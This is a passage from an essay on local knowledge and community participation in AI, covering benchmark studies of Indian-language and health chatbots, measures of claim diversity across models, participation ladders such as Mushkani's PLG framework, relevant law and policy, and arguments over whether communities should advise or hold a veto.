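Native speakers then compared three models' answers. They preferred the Chinese model Qwen3 to the much smaller Sarvam-M, and ranked Meta's Llama 3.1, the largest of the three, last. Two AI models also marked the answers and gave nearly all of them high marks. Their scores had a correlation of only about 0.13 with people's scores, compared with 0.40 with each other. This is a reason for caution about any test that relies on AI marking, though IndQA at least gives its marker detailed criteria for each question.

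Some of the mismatch may come from the people, who weren't doctors and judged accuracy by whether an answer seemed trustworthy. If two of them would often disagree about the same answer, no marker could match their scores closely, for the same reason that limited the route planner's results in Huddersfield. There is some evidence from specialists in *Beyond the Rubric*, in which Dey, Manvi S and colleagues (2025) tested an Indian reproductive-health chatbot on 330 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's health benchmark. The automated marking rated the answers poorly, but public health experts and trained annotators judged many of them medically accurate and culturally appropriate.

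The community method also works on a larger scale. *UPDESH* (2025) repeated it with 4,399 questions in 11 languages, covering education, finance and law as well as health. In August 2026, a research group at IIT Madras and the company Josh Talks AI launched a platform for testing AI on Indian languages, accents and legal reasoning (Rediff, *Voice Of India Platform To Assess AI Systems For Indian Contexts*, 2026). But the people who write these tests can't make a company fix a model that scores badly.

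### Whether models narrow what people read

If most people get their information from the same few models, ideas that those models seldom mention could drop out of use. The economist Andrew Peterson calls this "knowledge collapse". Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured the variety of claims that 27 models make about 155 topics. They gave each model 200 differently worded requests on every topic, broke the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims and grouped the claims that meant the same thing. They then calculated the effective number of different claims,

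D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of all claims that fall in group i. If four claims turn up equally often, D is 4. If one makes up 70% of the total and the other three 10% each, D is only about 2.6.

The results partly contradict the fear of collapse. Diversity has risen over the past three years in every model family tested except Qwen, with especially large gains in GPT-5 and Gemma 3. But even GPT-5, the most diverse model, averaged 2,621 on the diversity measure, compared with 3,110 for the top 40 Google results on each topic. Giving models web pages to consult raised their diversity considerably.

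Few people open 40 search results or ask a chatbot the same thing in 200 ways, so the comparison concerns what a whole population might come across. One person's reading could easily be narrower with either source. The comparison also measures diversity rather than accuracy, so a model that invented a new date for a battle every time would score well. Such inventions might partly explain why smaller models were more diverse than larger ones, although Wright and colleagues suspect that larger models memorise more and so repeat themselves.

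Their finding about language is the most relevant to local knowledge. For topics from eight countries, they compared the models' claims with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. In five of the countries, the models reflected the English articles significantly more than the local-language ones, and the reverse was true in none. All the requests were in English, so asking in the local language might produce different answers. The team also chose only topics with a reasonably good English Wikipedia article, so the comparison doesn't cover most of what people know about their own street.

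### Whether better models will learn it anyway

Efforts to add local knowledge to models may turn out to be unnecessary, because models keep improving and a more capable one, trained on more text, might learn it anyway. Scores on IndQA nearly tripled between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5, before the test was public. Commercial models learned to write standard Māori although Te Hiku Media refused to sell its recordings. Insisting on a locally built model can also mean accepting weaker general performance. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) puts Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model about 10 points behind Claude Opus 5 on a hard test of general knowledge, and about 15 behind the leader on graduate-level science.

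The argument is largely right for knowledge that has been published online. The remaining problem is which account a model gives by default. Suppose tourists have written 900 web pages about a festival and the people who hold it have written ten. A model may have learned both versions and still give the tourists' version unless someone asks for the other. Pointing the model to the ten pages would fix this and is much easier than changing how a company trains its models.

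Models cannot learn from documents that don't exist, and no document recorded the Cumbrian farmers' knowledge that hill sheep lose condition behind a fence. A very capable model might still work out some unwritten knowledge. It could infer from general information about streams and trees that leaves might block culverts in autumn, and flag the need to check for a culvert on Mill Lane, but a resident or a camera would have to supply the answer. People also tell chatbots a great deal about their lives and work. If companies train on those conversations, later models may learn much that used to be unwritten, without any formal participation. That would weaken the case for formal participation as a source of knowledge, but make it more important to ask whether people had agreed to this use of their conversations.

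Some local knowledge changes too fast for training to capture. In the records of the Indian health chatbots, a user asked which days pregnant women can have check-ups under a certain scheme. A model can look up the timetable if the clinic posts it online. But if the clinic changes the day and tells only the patients who come in, even the most capable model will send a woman on the wrong day.

More capable models make it harder for communities to protect knowledge they restrict. If a model works out a people's hunting sites from scattered reports, it has learned local knowledge that the hunters wanted to keep private. Developers cannot tell from test scores whether the model should have learned it.

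For the other kinds of knowledge, an experiment could settle much of the dispute. Local people in several places would write questions with checkable answers, such as which road floods first or when the clinic opens. Researchers would sort the questions in advance by whether the answers are written down, unwritten or recently changed. They would keep the questions secret so that no company could train on them, and would include even those that current models get right. Each new general-purpose model would answer the questions three times, first with only what it can find itself, then with notes from local people, and then with the same amount of material from outsiders. Comparing the last two attempts would show whether any improvement came from local knowledge or just from extra material. People would mark the answers against the facts.

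If the benefit of local notes shrinks towards zero with each generation of models, even for unwritten and recently changed knowledge, then better models learn that knowledge unaided and the epistemic case for participation at this scale fails. Suppose instead that over three generations, models without the notes improve from 70% to 95% on questions about written knowledge but only from 30% to 40% on the rest, while models with the notes get 90% on both. Companies could then rely on ordinary training for written knowledge but would still need local people for the rest.

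## Whether communities should advise or decide

An AI company could pay nurses in Kerala for notes on how their clinics work, use the notes to improve its model, and then sell the model to those clinics against the nurses' advice. On one view, the company has done enough because it consulted the nurses and took their knowledge seriously. On the other, the nurses should have had some power over whether and how their clinics use the model.

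Measuring the model's accuracy can't settle whether communities should advise or decide, because the company may have used the nurses' knowledge well. The epistemic case for participation supports sharing power mainly if people stop offering information once they see nobody acts on it. This is plausible but needs evidence. The justice case supports sharing power more directly, though a right to be heard is much weaker than a right to decide.

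### From consultation to veto

Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on public involvement in its urban programmes, published the best-known scale of citizen participation in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). Its eight rungs run from manipulation, in which officials use a committee to win support for their own plan, up to citizen control. Arnstein called consultation, the fourth rung, tokenism when officials offer nothing more, because people who speak at a hearing have no assurance that anyone will act on what they say.

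Mushkani offers a scale for AI as part of Pluralistic Lifecycle Governance (PLG), a framework for auditing how much say affected people have over a system from design to retirement. The table applies the scale's six grades to a city that wants to publish a map of how inclusive each street feels, with scores much like those from the *Street Review* project in Montréal.

| Grade | What participants can do | Example |
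|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Speak | Residents comment on a draft map |
| Co-design | Influence categories or ways of working | Residents help define "inclusive" |
| Delegated authority | Make one defined decision | A residents' panel sets how detailed the map is |
| Veto or pause | Stop a release or use under stated conditions | The panel blocks a map that would stigmatise a street |
| Appeal | Get a response from a named decision-maker | A shopkeeper disputes a score and an official has to answer |
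| Binding review | Hold up a decision until a set review is complete | The city can't publish until the review ends |

The grades can't simply be ranked by how much influence they give a community. An appeal must be answered, but it can be rejected. A binding review can delay the map without changing it. A panel that can veto publication may have less influence than the people who helped decide, two years earlier, what the map would measure, because vetoing a bad map doesn't produce a good one.

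Mushkani's term for the power to make or change decisions is procedural authority, which is one of PLG's five dimensions:

- Ontological openness: affected people can contest the system's categories, labels, stand-in measures and targets.
- Epistemic inclusion: several kinds of knowledge, including lived experience, count as evidence.
- Procedural authority: participants have decision rights as well as a chance to speak.
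- Evaluation pluralism: developers report disagreement, neutral answers and unreliable labels instead of hiding them in an average.
- Lifecycle accountability: someone remains responsible for these commitments after the launch.

An auditor looks for documents on each dimension and rates that dimension as documented, partially documented, absent or unknown. If auditors disagree, they record the disagreement instead of averaging their ratings. PLG's most useful rule is that disclosure doesn't count as authority. A company that publishes a list of its model's categories hasn't shown that anyone outside the company could change them. Workshop minutes show that residents spoke, but they are evidence of authority only if the developers had to follow the workshop's conclusions or at least reply to them.

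Mushkani's own projects have gaps by this standard. Their records of what participants said are good, but the evidence that participants had lasting authority over publication, revision and use is partial or missing.

PLG also has a weakness, because either a veto or a right to a reply from a named official counts as evidence of procedural authority. A panel that can stop the map and a panel that can only demand an explanation could therefore both receive "documented", so an auditor should report the grade as well.

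Mushkani says the PLG framework has not yet been validated. Nobody has shown that two auditors using it would reach the same findings about the same system, or that it leads to better decisions. Mushkani suggests that independent auditors try it on other people's systems and track what changes as a result.

### How much say participants usually get

Most projects that involve communities mainly consult them. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reviewed published projects and interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners. It found that developers mostly asked people for their preferences or for comments on a design, and seldom let them decide what to build or whether to build it.

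*Going Public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023) examined participation at commercial AI laboratories. The 12 practitioners and experts interviewed thought participation was good for society, but described it as expensive, scattered among separate teams and at risk of exploiting people. The laboratories' efforts gave participants no decision-making power. Interviews with 12 people can't show how common this is, and both studies are three years old. But the 1,002 Americans who later helped write principles for a chatbot also had no say over whether Anthropic would adopt their version.

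*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) brings together many of the exceptions. In a data cooperative, members own the pooled data and run the cooperative much as members run a credit union. In a data trust, a trustee has a legal duty to act in the interests of the people the data describe. Both give people real power over data, but a group that controls its data may still depend on a large company for the computers needed to train a model.

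Participation can also serve different ends. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, distinguish between involving people to improve an algorithm's performance, to improve the way developers design it, and to explore together what a community wants. A company can achieve the first without the others. For example, if speakers of a small language correct its transcripts, its product improves even if the speakers gain nothing.

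*Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "participation-washing" for exercises that make a project look more democratic than it is. It also argues that much participation is work, often unpaid, and that developers should recognise it as work. Picking out the traffic lights in a grid of photographs to prove you are human is probably an example.

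Paying panel members is affordable but doesn't remove the burden of taking part. Suppose 12 residents sit on a panel that meets for two hours a month and requires two more hours of reading. Together they work 576 hours a year, which would cost £8,640 at £15 an hour. That is a small part of most software budgets, but the hours are a lot to ask of volunteers. If ten agencies want similar panels from the same neighbourhood, they must find 120 people or exhaust the same 12. Mushkani therefore treats pay, translation, accessible meetings and a limit on what each panel has to decide as requirements.

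People who have time for evening meetings may not be typical of the community they speak for, which can also lead to the elite capture Táíwò warns about. Katherine Levine Einstein, David Glick and Maxwell Palmer studied the minutes of meetings about new housing in 97 Massachusetts cities and towns. The residents who spoke were more likely than other voters to be older, male and homeowners, and most of them opposed the housing.

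Choosing people by lot only partly helps. In 2019, the organisers of a citizens' assembly on climate change, commissioned by committees of Britain's House of Commons, wrote to 30,000 households. Fewer than 6% replied that they were willing to take part, and from these the organisers chose about 110 people to match the population on characteristics such as age and education. A random panel may also include nobody who knows about the blocked culvert on Mill Lane. An elected council has the advantage that people can vote it out. Many Indigenous peoples already have their own governments, so an agency that wants to work with them doesn't need to create a panel.

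### What law and policy require

A law or policy can give people a voice, oblige someone to respond to them, or give them a binding right. Under UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which its member states adopted in 2021, governments should involve different groups throughout a system's life and assess its effects in ways that let citizens take part. As a recommendation, it gives communities a voice only where a government chooses to follow it.

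Other UN bodies differ in how much they ask for. According to the United Nations, in 2025 its Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues stressed the "meaningful inclusion" of Indigenous peoples in AI. United Nations University's *AI Governance Shaped by Indigenous Peoples* (2026) summarises an opinion piece by two of its researchers, Gio Lugo Miole and Jonghwi Park, who want recognition of Indigenous peoples' "meaningful authority" over AI systems. Inclusion could mean taking part in a workshop, while authority suggests that the workshop's decisions count, though neither text is binding.

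The European Union's AI Act (2024) is binding, but the rights it creates belong mostly to individuals. Public bodies and some companies must assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before they use it. Under the Act's preamble, they can involve representatives of the people affected but don't have to. Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system at work. Anyone who suspects a violation can complain to a regulator, and a person seriously harmed by a decision can often demand an explanation of the system's role in it. A woman who loses her benefits may therefore be entitled to an explanation, but the Act doesn't give her neighbourhood a right to reject the system. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying many of them by up to 16 months.

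The AI risk framework published in 2023 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends that organisations collect and act on feedback from people outside the team that built a system. It also recommends giving affected communities a way to report problems and appeal against results. If followed, these measures would give communities a voice and organisations a duty to respond. But the framework is voluntary, so companies are not legally required to comply.

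New Zealand's *Algorithm Charter* (2020) is also voluntary. Government agencies that sign it promise to consult people their algorithms affect, include a Māori perspective and provide a way to challenge decisions. Under a separate 2019 agreement, the national statistics agency works with a group of tribal leaders as an equal partner on data but keeps its legal powers. These arrangements give Māori a voice and some assurance of a response. Hill reports that the technologist Amber Craig wants the data to remain in Māori hands, and the arrangements fall well short of that.

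Canada has a mixture of all three. Its *Impact Assessment Act* requires officials who review major projects, such as mines, to consider any Indigenous knowledge they receive, and protects knowledge shared in confidence. The officials can still approve the project. A 2021 law commits the federal government to aligning its laws with the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which recognises a right to control traditional knowledge, but the law doesn't by itself give a community a veto over an AI system.

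The strongest Canadian arrangements are contracts. Since 2012, Ontario's First Nations have had an agreement with ICES, a research institute that holds the province's health records. Under it, a First Nations committee decides whether researchers may use data that identify First Nations people. The agreement puts much of OCAP into practice and gives First Nations a binding right over a specific dataset. It does not cover a hospital elsewhere that buys a model trained on other data.

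### The 2022 White House guidance

The United States government has also addressed how officials should treat Indigenous knowledge in general. The White House (2022) announced guidance for every federal agency on including it in research, policy and decisions. In the guidance, the White House's science and environment offices (OSTP and CEQ, 2022) told agencies to respect tribal sovereignty and acknowledged the need for consent and honest engagement. In a handbook dated 17 January 2025, three days before the administration changed, the Department of the Interior (2025) called for free, prior and informed consent and for payment to the people who share their knowledge.

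These documents set out how officials should behave but didn't give tribes a general right to decide. In a December 2024 overview, *Indigenous Knowledge and Data*, the Congressional Research Service described federal policies on such knowledge as disparate and largely up to agency staff. It also noted that consent can conflict with laws that require agencies to publish their data. In the Department of the Interior's (2025) summary of comments on the handbook, one commenter asked whether research questions ever came from Indigenous communities or mostly from the department's own needs. If they came mostly from the department's needs, Wynne's complaint about expert panels applies here too, because communities are giving advice after someone else has chosen the question.

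In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to follow "gold standard science". The order revoked a 2021 memorandum on scientific integrity and required agencies to rescind conflicting policies from the Biden years, according to ASME's *White House Issues ‘Restoring Gold Standard Science’ Executive Order*. The order didn't name the guidance on Indigenous knowledge, whose formal status is unclear. The guidance's 2022 announcement is now on an archived website marked as historical material. The Interior Department reversed several science policies in September 2025, according to its *Interior Department Restores Gold Standard Science Across Federal Decision-Making* (2025). But the department's online list, *Handbooks*, still included its handbook on Indigenous knowledge during a later government shutdown.

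The new standards don't exclude Indigenous knowledge as such. They include reproducibility, transparency and falsifiability (OSTP, 2025), and Harry Brower's claim about whales under the ice was falsifiable. Transparency is more of a problem, because an agency can't keep the location of a sacred site secret and also publish all the data behind its decision to protect the site.

Binding duties to consult the public can also be weakened. *Defending Tribal Sovereignty*, a report by the advocacy group National Wildlife Federation, describes how the Interior Department moved most of its rules for environmental reviews from binding regulations into a handbook. The department now has to invite public comments on draft reviews only when a statute requires it. Otherwise, officials can choose whether to ask people who were previously guaranteed a chance to comment.

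Private bodies can sometimes give communities more leverage. Native News Online's *Indigenous Scholars Establish Guidelines for Governance of Indigenous Data in Scholarly Publishing* (2026) reports on guidelines from a team led by Lydia Jennings. A journal that made such guidelines a condition of publication could reject a paper if its authors had ignored a community's rules, and most researchers would take that seriously.

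### UNESCO's meeting on Indigenous data commons

On 22 September 2026, UNESCO, Microsoft and The GovLab, a research group based in New York, held a working lunch on Indigenous data commons. These are shared arrangements through which communities set the terms for using their languages and cultural data. The GovLab (2026) announced it in advance as an invitation-only event for about 15 to 20 Indigenous data experts and current or potential partners.

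UNESCO published its own account of the meeting, *Turning global interest into support for Indigenous-led AI*, on 21 October. AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026) reports that the meeting called for a shift from inclusion to genuine decision-making power from the earliest stages of design. UNESCO also stressed that Indigenous-led projects need sustained resources, skills and relationships.

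The meeting didn't create any rights or duties. A related incubator gives Indigenous-led teams six months of online training and mentoring. The GovLab received 180 applications from more than 50 countries for five or six places, so about 97% will miss out. AIthropology Lab also notes that a technology company, Microsoft, helped convene the discussion about the terms on which communities should share their data. That doesn't discredit the conclusions, but communities could more easily refuse Microsoft's terms if they had other funding.

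### Objections to a local veto

Waiting for approval can hurt people. In early results from the Swedish screening trial, AI-supported reading found about one more cancer per thousand women. If the same difference held in a region that screens 20,000 women a year, a panel that took a year to approve the software would delay the detection of about 20 cancers.

Each additional veto also makes approval less likely. Suppose several groups can each block a system, and each independently approves 90% of proposals. With three groups, 73% of proposals survive, but with ten only 35% do. In 1998 the legal scholar Michael Heller described how shops in post-communist Moscow stood empty because too many bodies had the right to block their use, while traders sold goods from kiosks on the pavement outside.

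But going ahead without consent can waste more time than asking for it. In 2013 an American non-profit called inBloom launched a $100 million system for storing pupils' data. Parents objected that nobody had asked them, states withdrew, and inBloom closed the following year. In a similar debate over environmental reviews, critics blame the reviews for delaying roads and power lines, while the National Wildlife Federation replies that they have given tribes one of their few structured chances to raise concerns early.

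A deadline can limit the delay. A city could give its panel 60 days to object to the street map, with reasons, and publish the map if the panel doesn't respond. That rule wouldn't work for a people's secret hunting sites, because a lack of response doesn't mean they have agreed to share them.

A group can also use its power to harm others. Mill Lane's residents might want a barrier that keeps the stream out of their houses but sends it into the next street. A neighbourhood might ask for cameras that flag anyone who looks out of place. Mushkani would exclude demands like the one for cameras, because a model shouldn't treat the presence of marginalised people as a danger. Whoever excludes a demand should explain what they excluded and why, and allow an appeal.

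Communities can also disagree with each other. The National Wildlife Federation describes the Gwich'in people's opposition to oil drilling in the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge, where the caribou they depend on give birth. But many Iñupiat leaders in Kaktovik, the only village on the refuge's coastal plain, support drilling. Someone would have to decide which community counts as "the local community" before it could have a veto.

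Local authority can also conflict with equal treatment. If Allegheny County let each neighbourhood choose the risk score at which screeners investigate a family, two children in equal danger could get different protection because of their addresses. Voters already accept that local governments set different rules on many things. This is a poor argument for local control of child protection, because the child has no vote and can't move, though it is a fair argument for local control of street maps.

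American courts have treated tribes differently from ethnic groups. In *Morton v. Mancari* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld a hiring preference for members of recognised tribes in the federal Bureau of Indian Affairs because it considered the preference political rather than racial. In *Rice v. Cayetano* (2000), it struck down a rule that let only people of Hawaiian ancestry vote for the trustees of a state agency. A tribal government's control over its own data is therefore much easier to defend in court than a city panel that reserves votes for one ethnic group.

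The objections are weakest when a decision mainly affects the people who make it, as when the Havasupai refuse new studies of their blood. They are much stronger when the burdens fall on others. They also apply to questions of fact, such as whether lead in the water is safe, because a vote can't change the answer. For systems that affect several groups, a local panel could have the power to pause a release until the agency answers its objections in public, with an elected council making the final decision. This would give the panel more than an advisory role without letting it impose its choice on everyone else.

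### Evidence that shared authority improves outcomes

The political economist Elinor Ostrom found the best evidence that communities can govern something valuable by themselves. Garrett Hardin had argued in 1968 that people will ruin any shared pasture, because each herder gets the full benefit of an extra animal but bears only part of the damage. Ostrom studied irrigation systems, fisheries and forests that communities had managed for generations without ruining them.

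Garrido-Merchán applies to AI the eight features that Ostrom found in lasting arrangements for managing shared resources. These arrangements have clear boundaries, rules that fit local conditions, and ways for members to change the rules. Members monitor each other, impose penalties that start small, and have cheap ways to settle disputes. The government respects their right to organise, and large systems have several layers. An advisory panel can't change the rules, so Ostrom's work is a reason to expect more from communities that can.

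The comparison has limits. An irrigator can see when a neighbour takes too much water, but a community usually can't see what a company does with a copy of its recordings. Unlike taking water, copying data doesn't use them up, although Garrido-Merchán notes that the labour of maintaining them is scarce. And a community's success in keeping its fishery alive for a century is weak evidence about whether it would improve a flood model.

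Experiments in other fields have had mixed results. Martina Björkman and Jakob Svensson organised meetings in Uganda at which residents and clinic staff discussed the clinic's performance and agreed on improvements. In their 2009 study of 50 communities, deaths among children under five were 33% lower after a year. Pia Raffler, Daniel Posner and Doug Parkerson later tested a similar programme with 376 health centres. Treatment improved a little, but child deaths didn't fall. In both programmes residents could monitor staff and complain but couldn't dismiss anyone, so the studies don't show what effect that power would have had.

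Benjamin Olken came closer to testing a transfer of power. In 49 Indonesian villages, he randomly varied whether people chose local development projects at a meeting, which a small number of residents attended, or by a direct vote. Villagers who voted were much more satisfied, though the two methods led to mostly similar projects. People may therefore value having power even when it changes little. So a survey showing that participants were satisfied isn't evidence that they made an AI system better.

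Researchers could test whether giving residents decision-making power helps by recruiting towns that are about to adopt the same flood-warning system and randomly assigning them to three groups. The first would have no residents' panel, the second would have a panel that advises, and the third would have a panel that could also pause the system and require changes. The panels would otherwise be identical, with the same pay and access to engineers, so comparing the second and third groups would separate the effect of power from the effect of being heard. The researchers would decide in advance how to count missed floods, false alarms, costs and delays, and would include streets with nobody on the panel to check whether the panels mainly helped their own members.

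Such a trial would need many towns. By the usual standards (an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm), the smallest difference it could reliably detect is about 2.8 × √(2/n) standard deviations, where n is the number of towns in each group. With 30 towns per group, that is 0.72 standard deviations, a large effect. Detecting a difference of 0.2 would take about 390 towns per group. Researchers might need fewer towns if they measured something that happens often, such as how long engineers take to fix a fault after a resident reports it. If faults were fixed sooner and warnings improved across the whole town when panels had the power to decide, that would be good evidence for letting communities decide. If advisory panels did just as well, accuracy would be a reason to listen to residents but not to give them a veto.
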